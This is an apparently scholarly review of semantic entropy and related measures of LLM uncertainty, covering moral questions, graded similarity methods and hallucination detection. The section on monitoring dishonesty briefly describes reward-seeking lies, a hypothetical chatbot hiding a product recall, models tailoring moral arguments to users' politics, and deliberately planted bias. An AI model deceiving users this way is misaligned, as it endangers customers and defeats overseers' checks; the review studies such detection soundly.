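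In papers from the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue for the same grouping in a different way. They reject the theory that "wrong" refers to whichever natural property regulates people's use of the word. They imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" to guide and criticise conduct just as we do. Properties described by a theory about consequences regulate the use of these words on Earth, while properties described by a theory about duties regulate it on Twin Earth. If the theory they reject were true, the two peoples would mean different things by "wrong", and they would not really disagree when one called an act wrong and the other denied it. Horgan and Timmons think it is clear that the two peoples would disagree about morality, so the word must mean the same on both planets.

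David Plunkett and Tim Sundell later questioned that last step. People can disagree while using a word in different senses, because they may be arguing about how it ought to be used. The impression that two people really disagree would then not prove that they mean the same thing by the word.

If one model gives ten answers, most of these theories would let a judge group together all those that say "it is wrong". The exception is the theory that "wrong" refers to the speaker's standards. On that theory, the same words may say different things in different answers, because a model may not have one set of standards. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, describes an experiment in which models adapted their moral arguments to the political identity mentioned in the prompt.

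### Grouping by the chosen action

The simplest way to apply semantic entropy to moral questions is to ignore reasons and group answers by what they recommend. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, wrote or generated 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better, such as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. They gave the scenarios to 28 models and calculated the entropy of the chosen actions.

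The researchers told the models to answer with a single letter, with "yes" or "no", or by repeating one of the actions exactly, and not to begin with "I cannot". They discarded invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to one version of a question, they recorded an even split, so a model that always refused would appear completely uncertain. In the expenses example, a choice between "I report her" and "I don't report her" would leave no room for "it depends", and the entropy would be 0.

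Most models were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, usually preferred one action. Their average entropy was 0.7, which Scherrer and colleagues equate with a split of about 80 to 20. That figure must be in bits, because such a split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and 0.7 nats would mean an even split. They suggest that training on human preferences gave some of these models leanings that carried over to questions without a clear answer.

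They also asked each question in six forms, combining three wordings with both orders of the two actions. Some small models were certain within each form but changed their choice between forms. A model that always picks the first option has an entropy of 0 within each order and 0.69 when the two orders are combined, although this variation has nothing to do with morality.

Later researchers have kept the grouping by action or verdict. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) prompts models to take a clear stance in at most 50 words and adds a third group for answers that don't, which raises the maximum score to 1.10. The models were mostly consistent, though o3 varied more than the others.

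Value questions usually have no answer key, so researchers can't calculate an AUROC for detecting wrong answers and need something else for the score to predict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses stability. Four models judged 2,939 everyday dilemmas several times, then judged nearly 30,000 altered versions. Alterations changed the verdict most often on dilemmas where the original verdicts had varied. Some of this link is unavoidable, because a model whose verdicts are evenly split will often give a different verdict even when the dilemma is unchanged. Still, the link is some evidence that entropy over verdicts measures a real property of the model's answers, even when those answers can't be marked right or wrong.

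### Grouping by reasons

Grouping value judgements by verdict hides much of their variation. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for many of them, choose reasons from fixed lists. Three of the five human annotators judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

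In one case, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Grouping these answers by verdict would put them all together, but grouping them by reason would separate "irrelevant" from "morally wrong."

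In cases of everyday wrongdoing, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two respondents' reasons by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. The overlap averaged 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 between people, and 0.69 between the three leading models. The low overlap between people and models looks less striking given that people also overlapped little with each other. A judge that compares reasons would therefore find a wide spread even among people who reach the same verdict. All five annotators had a similar cultural background, so a more varied group might have agreed even less.

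In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) calculated entropy over the reasons given for judgements. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum, with an average of 32 human judgements each, and asked models for the same number of judgements. A classifier extracted the values mentioned in each explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average entropy of these values was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

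These scores also depend on which values are treated as the same. The classifier found 3,783 different value expressions, which the team reduced to 60 groups using an embedding method, a language model and five human reviewers. Their list keeps "care" and "compassion" separate, but another team might have merged them. The human figure measures variety across many people, so it doesn't show that any one person was less certain than the models.

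The verdicts in this study show why low entropy can mislead. On dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Russo and colleagues want a model's answers to reflect the range of human opinion, and a model that did this perfectly on an evenly divided question would have an entropy of 0.69 by design.

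### Grouping by stance

Few studies have applied semantic entropy itself to free-form answers on moral or political questions, and none of those described here sorts the same answers both by verdict and by reason. The survey by Liang and colleagues gives an example in which a very small model words its answers to an opinion question in many ways but takes the same stance each time. The survey recommends measuring uncertainty over meanings in such cases, which assumes that the stance is the meaning. A reader who cared about the arguments for the stance might find several meanings in the same answers.

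The largest test, *Propaganda AI* (2025), reverses the usual interpretation of the score by treating low entropy on a contested topic as a warning that a model may be promoting one view. Min, Pham and colleagues gave five models 360 prompts on twelve sensitive topics and sampled six answers to each. GPT-4o-mini grouped the answers by mutual entailment. The method flags a model when its entropy is at most 0.3 and its main answer differs from those of at least 60% of the other models. It then ranks the flagged cases by a suspicion score that weights uniformity at 0.4 and disagreement with the other models at 0.6.

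The method flagged cases in nine of the twelve topics. For example, when asked about philosophical grounds for doubting vaccines, Mistral-7B consistently answered that there were no valid ones, while the other models mentioned arguments such as the precautionary principle. To check that the method can find a planted bias, the researchers trained four models to be negative about a public figure. The method flagged 71% to 100% of the prompts about that person, depending on the model. Min and colleagues stress that a flag is a reason to look more closely and does not prove error or intent.

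The flags depend heavily on the equivalence judge. With six answers, the lowest possible score above 0 is 0.45, for a split of five to one. A threshold of 0.3 therefore flags a model only if the judge puts all six answers in one group, and the flag is lost if the judge wrongly separates even one answer. This explains why the number of flagged cases stayed at 14 for every threshold tested from 0.2 to 0.4, and rose to 17 at 0.5. The prompts asked for explanations, and the answers could run to 1,000 tokens. Six long explanations would rarely entail one another in every detail, so either the flagged answers were nearly identical or GPT-4o-mini was comparing their overall stance.

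High scores are just as hard to interpret. Mistral's answers about the economic effects of two immigration policies fell into four groups and scored 1.33. The paper attributes this score to "genuine uncertainty and diverse perspectives". The only answer the paper prints names a benefit of each policy. If the other answers were similarly balanced, the four groups might differ only in which benefits they mention.

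### Doubt, deliberate balance and having no view

A model can be unsure, in the sense that it leans towards different answers and more information might settle the matter. It can present several views on purpose, because its developers trained it not to take sides. Or it can have no settled view at all, so that its answer follows from some accident of wording. Entropy does not separate these cases:

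| What lies behind the answers | Ten answers about the colleague | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A settled view | Ten recommend reporting her | 0 |
| Balance within each answer | Ten give the case for and against | 0 |
| Balance across answers | Five recommend it, five advise against it | 0.69 |
| Real doubt | Five recommend it, five advise against it | 0.69 |
| No view, only a habit of picking the first option | Five recommend it, five advise against it | 0.69 |

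A balanced answer need not express low confidence. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists 31 answers to the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Several state that there is no one right answer and never make a choice, but still give a confidence of 8, presumably out of 10. The 8 might express confidence that the question has no single answer, or the model might have supplied a number only because the prompt asked for one.

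Handing the decision to a person is similarly ambiguous. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models could either decide moral dilemmas themselves or hand them to a person, and they handed over 68% to 100% of them. The paper takes this as recognition that such dilemmas are inherently uncertain, but a trained habit of deferring on moral topics would produce the same figures. In one condition, Mistral Small handed over every dilemma, so the entropy of its decisions was 0.

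Researchers can separate some of these cases by changing what they ask. Reversing the order of the options, as Scherrer and colleagues did, exposes a model that merely picks the first. Researchers can also offer indecision as an explicit choice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asks which of two patients should receive a transplant and allows the answer "flip a coin". People showed more indecision than the models. But someone may choose the coin because she can't decide, or because she is certain that the patients have equal claims. Ten answers of "flip a coin" score 0, while ten answers split evenly between the patients score 0.69, although each patient has the same chance of getting the kidney in both cases.

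## Do measures of degree avoid the need to decide what is the same?

Sorting answers into groups requires deciding whether each pair says the same thing, but many answers differ only by degree. A model asked how many guests attended a wedding might reply "about 100" on one run and "about 110" on the next. Several researchers have proposed scoring how similar such answers are without first deciding whether they are the same.

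### Groups that depend on the order

Groups of matching answers are well defined only if sameness is transitive, and being nearly the same is not transitive. Suppose a model gives ten answers about the wedding: three of "about 100", four of "about 110" and three of "about 120". The judge treats figures ten apart as the same answer and figures twenty apart as different. Each verdict is sensible, but 100 matches 110 and 110 matches 120, while 100 does not match 120.

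The usual greedy procedure compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If a "110" comes first, every other answer matches it, so all ten form one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If a "100" comes first, the 110s join it and the 120s form a second group, so the answers split seven to three and the entropy is 0.61. Starting with a "120" also gives a seven-to-three split. In random order, the same ten answers would have an entropy of 0 four times out of ten and 0.61 the other six.

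Checking more pairs would not help. If an answer could join a group by matching any one member, the 110s would link all the answers into one group. If it had to match every member, the 110s could join either the 100s or the 120s, with no reason to prefer one over the other.

Kuhn and colleagues noticed no problem from the order of answers in practice, and a later count supports them, at least for short answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, asked for brief answers to TriviaQA questions, sampled five for each, and compared the groups with the judge's verdict on every pair. The usual procedure grouped two answers that did not entail each other about once in every 80 to 170 questions, depending on the model. It separated two answers that did entail each other about once in every 40 questions. Most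 trivia answers are names, which rarely form chains like the guest figures, so quantities and long descriptions may cause more problems.

*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) treats inconsistent verdicts as noise. The method has the judge compare every pair of answers, then uses spectral clustering to find the groups that best explain all the verdicts. Liu proves that, under mild assumptions, the estimated entropy approaches the true value as the number of answers grows. This helps when a judge makes random slips, but the wedding judge's inconsistent verdicts are not random slips, so there are no true groups to recover. The method also has to be given the number of groups or estimate it. For the wedding, that number can decide the result, since one group gives an entropy of 0 and three give 1.09.

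### An entropy computed from similarities

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as "apple" from "house". Their method puts the similarity of every pair of answers in a matrix and computes an entropy from the matrix. For the wedding, suppose the similarities are as follows:

| | 100 | 110 | 120 |
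| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The full matrix K has ten rows and ten columns, one for each answer. Dividing every entry by ten makes the diagonal add up to 1. The score is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics:

VNE(K) = −Tr(K ln K) = −Σ λ ln λ, summed over the eigenvalues λ of K.

Tr stands for the sum of the diagonal. The eigenvalues measure how much weight the matrix gives to each independent pattern of similarity. They add up to 1, so the formula can treat them like probabilities. Here they are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and seven zeros. The score is 0.90, the same as the semantic entropy of groups of six, three and one answers. Shuffling the answers does not change the eigenvalues, so their order no longer affects the score.

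Ordinary semantic entropy is a special case. If answers have a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the sample. Nikitin and colleagues prove that every grouping, including one weighted by token probabilities, has a matrix that reproduces its semantic entropy.

The formula needs a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and inconsistent yes-or-no verdicts can break that condition. Replacing each 0.5 in the wedding table with 1, for "the same", produces an eigenvalue of −0.14, which has no logarithm. Nikitin and colleagues avoid this by building the matrix in two steps. An NLI model first labels each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the total is the weight W of the link between the two answers. The second step turns the links into similarities with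 a heat kernel:

K = exp(−tL), where L = D − W.

D is a diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each answer's links. The formula describes heat that starts at one answer and flows along the links for a time t. Two answers are similar if much of the heat from one reaches the other. After rescaling, two answers on their own would get these scores:

| The judge's labels | Weight | Semantic entropy | Kernel entropy, t = 1 | Kernel entropy, t = 0.3 |
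| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction both ways | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neutral both ways | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Entailment one way, neutral the other | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Entailment both ways | 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The two BSkyB answers, the year and the full date, belong in the third row. Kernel entropy is much lower for this pair than for a contradiction if t is 1, but only slightly lower if t is 0.3. It stays above 0 even for plain paraphrases. Nikitin and colleagues chose t either by testing values on labelled questions or by plotting how quickly the entropy falls as links are added, and found that the two methods worked about equally well.

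They compared the method with semantic entropy on 12 models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five question-answering datasets, using ten answers per question and the same NLI model for both. The heat-kernel version had the higher AUROC in 72% of the 60 model-dataset pairs. For Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC averaged 0.79 over the five datasets, against 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True). For Falcon 40B Instruct, it led semantic entropy by about 0.04.

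That lead nearly vanished when the answers were very short, because short answers leave fewer partial matches for a graded score to use. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues sampled only five brief answers per question. Over four datasets, kernel entropy averaged 0.804 and semantic entropy 0.802 with Llama-2-7b. With Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.787 and 0.782.

### Averaging over pairs

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, use a simpler formula. If f(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j, and n is the number of answers, their score is

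−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ).

The inner sum is large when answer i has many close neighbours, so a sample of similar answers gets a low score. The setting τ controls how much the closest neighbours dominate the sum. With τ = 1 and the similarities in the wedding table, the score is −2.94. Ten identical answers would score −3.30, and ten entirely dissimilar ones would score −2.46. Negative scores are not a problem because only the ranking of questions matters. The formula also reduces to semantic entropy if f takes one fixed value within groups and minus infinity between them.

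The researchers were concerned about longer answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered SQuAD questions, answer length and the number of groups had a correlation of 0.83. When ten answers form ten groups, the answer-counting version of semantic entropy is always 2.30, whether the answers nearly agree or contradict each other. A graded score can still differ between these cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini on five question-answering datasets, and report better average AUROCs for their score than for semantic entropy, kernel entropy and the other baselines. The black-box version of kernel entropy did worse in these tests than counting answers in groups, so its earlier advantage may not carry over to other models. Nguyen and colleagues' score also came first with Phi-3-mini on two summarisation and two translation datasets.

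### Vague answers and unseen answers

Evidential semantic entropy, the method of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, represents two kinds of ignorance, one from vague answers and the other from answers that never appeared in the sample. It does not use the NLI model's confidence in its labels, which remain yes or no.

Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. The sampled answers are George VI, with a total probability of 0.5 over two spellings, and "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii", with 0.1 each. The remaining 0.2 belongs to answers the sample missed. Semantic entropy leaves out this remainder and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1, which gives a score of 1.07.

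The evidential method lets probability rest on a set of possibilities. "Queen elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or another Queen Elizabeth, so its 0.1 goes to the pair. The missing 0.2 goes to the set of all five possibilities, which includes "someone else". The method then divides each amount equally among the members of its set:

P(θ) = Σ m(A)/|A|, summed over the sets A that contain θ.

Here m(A) is the probability assigned to the set A and |A| is the number of possibilities in it. The five possibilities get probabilities of 0.54, 0.19, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.04, which have an entropy of 1.27. If all the sampled answers were half as probable, the missing share would rise to 0.6 and the score to 1.52, while semantic entropy would stay at 1.07.

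In tests on 10 models and four datasets, this method beat each of seven baselines, including kernel entropy, significantly more often than chance. The gains were small. With Llama-2-7b, its average AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.802 for semantic entropy. With Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.795 and 0.782. Some of the benefit comes from the missing share alone, which was the better score for Llama-2-7b on two of the four datasets.

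The evidential method still sorts answers into groups, so it still has the wedding problem. It merges answers that entail each other, starting with the first such pair it finds, and drops any entailment that only one of the merged answers had. The 110s are therefore grouped with either the 100s or the 120s. With three, four and three answers, the entropy is 0.61 in both cases, leaving aside the missing share. With two, four and four, it would be 0.67 if the 110s joined the 100s and 0.50 if they joined the 120s.

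### Grouping by distance

Another approach replaces the NLI model with embeddings and groups answers whose embeddings are close together. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, attach the question to each answer before embedding it. They choose the number of groups by comparing how compact the groups are with how far apart they are, and reject any grouping with a group that is too spread out. The centre of each group is one of the actual answers, so a person can read it to see what the group is supposed to mean.

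They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters on five datasets, and describe the results as competitive with entailment-based grouping, with limited loss of performance. For each model and dataset, they tuned the limit on looseness by picking the distance between 0.10 and 0.50 that gave the best AUROC. On their scale, these two distances correspond to cosine similarities of 0.995 and 0.875 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction). Falcon-7B-Instruct tended to get a strict limit and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat a relaxed one. What counts as "the same" therefore varies by model, depending on which limit best detected wrong answers in that test. The tuning also needs labelled answers, which semantic entropy does not.

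As the paper describes it, the method returns a single group only if the embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise starts from two groups. Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "It's Paris" would then be split into two groups, even though they give the same answer.

*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from embeddings, with AUROC up to 9.3% higher than semantic entropy. It merges groups of answers whose average cosine similarity is at least 0.95, then adjusts the entropy for how similar the answers in each group are. The paper also marks an answer as correct if its embedding has a similarity above 0.95 to the reference answer's. The same errors can therefore affect both grouping and marking, which may inflate the result.

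### Longer answers

Graded scores should help most with long answers, because long answers rarely entail each other in every detail. Few of the tests include any.

| Method | Tasks tested | Gain over semantic entropy | Length of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel entropy (Nikitin and colleagues) | Five question-answering datasets | Higher AUROC in 72% of 60 tests | Short answers to questions |
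| Pairwise score (Nguyen and colleagues) | Five question-answering, two summarisation and two translation datasets | Better on average in every task | One sentence |
| Evidential entropy (Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues) | Four question-answering datasets | About 0.01 in AUROC for two models | As brief as possible |
| Embedding groups (Raveendran and colleagues) | Five question-answering datasets | Roughly level | Names, dates, numbers and short statements |

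The summaries and translations are the best evidence that gains hold beyond short factual answers, but even these are single sentences. On the question-answering datasets, the "longer" answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini averaged only four or five words. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scoring a paragraph sentence by sentence and combining the results, but they did not test this. Evidential entropy is a poor fit for long answers because any one long text has a tiny probability, so nearly all the probability would count as missing. It also has no version that works without token probabilities.

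### Choosing a measure of similarity

Kernel entropy and the pairwise score do remove the need for transitivity, and with it the dependence on order. They could be said to dissolve the problem of sameness altogether, since nobody has to decide whether 100 and 110 are the same answer. But somebody has to decide how similar they are. The 0.5 in the wedding table was arbitrary, and the score depends on it:

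| Similarity of figures ten apart | Kernel entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 |

Even if words are only more or less alike in meaning, as Goodman held, someone must still choose how to compare answers, because how alike two answers are depends, just as sameness does, on what the user wants to know. Liang and colleagues' survey makes this choice explicit in its notation, where every score over meanings uses a relation R that someone defines from outside the model, whether R returns a yes-or-no answer or a number.

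A graded measure has a practical advantage, because a small error in a similarity usually moves the score a little, while a wrong yes or no can move it a lot. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches by changing only one step of their method. Letting each answer belong partly to several groups gave a higher AUROC than forcing it into one, on all four datasets they tried with a small Llama model. This result favours degrees, but it is indirect evidence about semantic entropy because the single groups did not come from mutual entailment.

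The worst errors come from measures that capture the wrong kind of similarity. Embeddings largely reflect topic and the contexts in which words appear, so a claim may lie close to its negation. Li and Du combined embedding similarity with entailment and varied the balance. An even mixture worked best, and relying almost entirely on embeddings worked worst. They attribute this to the high similarity between embeddings of related but factually inconsistent answers, which makes the model look too certain. Even the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained to recognise the key fact placed contradictory answers fairly close together.

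These experiments do not test negation directly, and embeddings sometimes handle it well. Abdaljalil and colleagues asked for the third planet from the sun and grouped six answers, including "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" and "I think it could be Earth". Their embeddings formed three groups, placing the first of these answers with Saturn and the second with Earth. The NLI model formed five groups, because the shorter answer about Saturn does not entail that the planet is not Earth. This is only one example, so it does not show how often either result occurs.

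The best measure also varies with the task. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, average word overlap was one of the weakest scores for question answering, but the best existing black-box score for summaries and translations.

Even if researchers agree on the similarities, they still have to choose a formula. For the wedding matrix, the kernel entropy of 0.90 corresponds to 2.46 equally likely meanings, while a score that estimates the effective number of meanings from a different set of eigenvalues gives 1.77. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that all these methods are forms of clustering, whether or not they name the groups. They compared semantic entropy with the eigenvalue score on a set of science questions, using one Qwen model. Of the 30% of questions that one score rated most uncertain, only about 42% were also in the other score's most uncertain 30%, compared with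 the 30% expected by chance.

### Starting from what the user stands to lose

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, take the similarity measure from the user's purposes. They begin with a loss r(a, b), which represents how bad it is to receive answer a when the right answer is b. The model's uncertainty is the smallest loss that a reply can be expected to bring:

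R = minₐ E[r(a, b)].

Here a ranges over the replies the system could give, and E is the average over answers b drawn from the model. The formula compares each possible reply with the sampled answers and never forms groups, so it does not need transitivity. For the wedding, the result depends on what the user needs:

| What the user needs | Loss when the reply is ten out | Loss when it is twenty out | Best reply | Expected loss |
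| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact figure | 1 | 1 | 110 | 0.6 |
| A figure as close as possible | 0.5 | 1 | 110 | 0.3 |
| A figure within ten | 0 | 1 | 110 | 0 |

For the user who can tolerate an error of ten, a reply of 110 has an expected loss of 0, but a reply of 100 has an expected loss of 0.3, because three of the ten answers are 120. This explains why the greedy procedure gave two different results, depending on which answer it happened to use as a reference. In Wang and Holmes's approach, the reference is the reply the user gets.

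A loss, unlike an ordinary similarity score, can also treat an overestimate differently from an underestimate. Someone hiring chairs for the wedding would rather have ten too many than ten too few, so the reply "about 120" might serve them best, even though "about 110" is more common.

Familiar measures are special cases of R. It is the variance if the reply is a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if the reply is a whole probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic. Wang and Holmes argue that mutual entailment is sometimes the wrong basis for the loss. A model might be certain of an answer and know many facts that each justify it, but mention different facts on each run. Few of these replies would entail one another, so semantic entropy would be as high as if the model were guessing, even though the differences wouldn't matter to a user who cares only about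 the answer.

They tested the idea on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, with models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 families. The utility, which is the opposite of a loss, was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how consistent two answers to a question were. The expected loss generally matched the actual loss better than two methods that ask the model about its own confidence. The exception was TruthfulQA, a dataset built to elicit common human misconceptions, where a model may repeat the same falsehood on every run.

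Another experiment, on translation from English into Kurdish and Tamil, used a measure that is not purely about meaning. The utility of a translation was its overlap with a reference translation in short strings of characters. Wang and Holmes estimated how much of the expected loss more examples would remove, and used this estimate to decide which sentences to send to a longer prompt, with 128 examples instead of four. With the GPT models, this selected sentences better than chance did. Total uncertainty sometimes did no better than chance, because it includes variation in wording that no number of examples would remove.

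Wang and Holmes say that heuristic scores may detect errors better than their approach in practice, especially if the model's probabilities are badly off. Their approach also assumes that someone can state the loss and calculate it with little computation. In the question-answering experiments, calculating the loss still meant asking a language model whether two answers agreed. The same ratings determined both the expected and the actual loss, so a mistake in the ratings could go unnoticed.

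A hospital that uses a model to look up doses could write down how harmful each kind of error is. The developer of a public chatbot usually can't, because they rarely know whether a question about wedding guests comes from a caterer or a gossip columnist. For advice about reporting a colleague, whoever defines the loss would have to decide how bad it is to skip the private conversation, which is part of what people disagree about.

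## Can these scores be used to watch for hallucination and dishonesty?

An alarm based on semantic entropy goes off when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, but only some causes of wrong answers make the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations. They exclude errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Such lies are one example of a model giving an answer that it has reason to treat as false, which can also happen when its instructions contain the truth.

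| Cause of the error | Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulation | When was a little-known economist born? | Five different dates, each given twice | 1.61 |
| Error learned from training data | What is the capital of Australia? | "Sydney" every time | 0 |
| Systematic reasoning error | How many days are there from 3 to 10 March, counting both? | "7" every time, from subtracting 3 from 10 | 0 |
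| Answer the model has reason to treat as false | Is this heater safe? (The shop has told its chatbot to hide a recall.) | "Yes" every time | 0 |
| No error | What is the capital of France? | "Paris" every time | 0 |

The score depends on whether a wrong answer repeats, whatever caused it. If the training data contains both the misconception and the truth, a model might answer "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" four times, for a score of 0.67. A slip in arithmetic can produce a different number on each run, and a chatbot that hides a product recall might invent a different excuse each time.

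In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3 8B a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Both wrongly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base model's choice changed, but the version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time. A score based on variation in the answers could therefore expose the base model's error but not the other model's.

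### The mix of errors determines the AUROC

When a dataset contains several kinds of error, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = Σ wₖAₖ, summed over the kinds of error k.

Here wₖ is the share of wrong answers that are of kind k, and Aₖ is the AUROC for that kind alone. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.9 for confabulations and 0.5, or chance, for errors that repeat. Its overall AUROC will be 0.79, the average in the 2024 study, if 72.5% of the wrong answers are confabulations, but 0.58 if only 20% are. These shares are not estimates, because the 0.9 is an assumption, but they show how the same detector can score well on one dataset and close to chance on another.

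Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because they counted every wrong answer, including kinds the method can't detect. This follows from the formula as long as the other kinds are harder to detect. They also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, because embedding regression can learn to recognise other kinds and still did worse than semantic entropy. That inference is less secure, because embedding regression may have been a weak detector.

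### Misconceptions and arithmetic slips

In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy computed from five sampled answers per question had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. Probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, scored 0.77 to 0.92. In a comparison of four models with up to 7 billion parameters, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

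The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. When one of five samples disagrees with the other four, the entropy calculated by counting answers is 0.50. Fewer than a quarter of the wrong answers can therefore have had even that much disagreement, which means the models mostly repeated their errors.

The comparison favours the probes because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and had them judge ready-made right and wrong answers instead of text the model had produced itself. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly, with an average AUROC on three other datasets of between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models.

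On those three datasets, P(True), which asks a model whether its answer is true, scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about the same as a method that reads the model's internal state, but it scored only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues did not run semantic entropy on the other three datasets, but the P(True) results suggest that the misconceptions in TruthfulQA cause scores based on a model's output to fail.

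Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 older models and found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted when they varied the prompt. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical dataset, were much more often random. The share of errors that persist also depends on the model. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, but shuffling the options changed Llama 2's answer on about 60% of questions and Llama 3's on 31%. An alarm based on these scores that works on one model may therefore miss far more errors on another model with the same accuracy.

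One study concludes that hallucination detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. In tests of four uncertainty scores on three datasets, the scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 cases, but between right and wrong answers in only six. None of those six was on TruthfulQA, so the conclusion is too strong for the other two datasets, where consistency carried some information about correctness. The study used multiple-choice questions and did not test semantic entropy.

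*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595, pooled over seven datasets, for entropy over groups made by an NLI model. The full detector combines 31 measurements and reached 0.812. All the data came from Mistral-7B, although the paper describes the detector as cross-model.

Neither figure is easy to interpret. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% on one dataset to 85% on another. Given the published dataset sizes and error rates, a score based only on which dataset a question came from would reach about 0.78. Within single datasets, the full detector scored between 0.54 and 0.75, although it had fewer training examples there. Bera and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 or less to every reference answer, which could penalise correct answers written as full sentences. Another entropy measure computed over groups of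 answers scored 0.28, meaning that it usually rated right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones. Such a strong reversal suggests a problem with the data or the marking, so the 0.595 is weak evidence about semantic entropy in general.

Semantic entropy did much better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used it to decide which questions a small model should pass to a larger one. Semantic entropy detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. Accuracy was up to nine points higher when the small model passed on the questions with the highest entropy than when it passed on the same number at random.

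Two things probably help on GSM8K. A slip at one of several steps can lead to a different wrong total on each run, so many errors produce a spread of answers. The researchers also extracted the short final answers before grouping, so the judge compared only those and not whole solutions.

A high AUROC can simply reflect how hard the questions are. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy seemed to work well, but a rule that used only the number of digits and operations in the question did equally well, so sampling added nothing to what the question already showed. On GSM8K, however, semantic entropy clearly beat a measure of difficulty based on the number of steps in the reference solution.

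### Errors that persist without repeating

Kim and colleagues divide confident errors by whether any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. Errors that can be corrected this way are recoverable. They call the rest "confabulations", but "persistent errors" is a clearer name because Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite.

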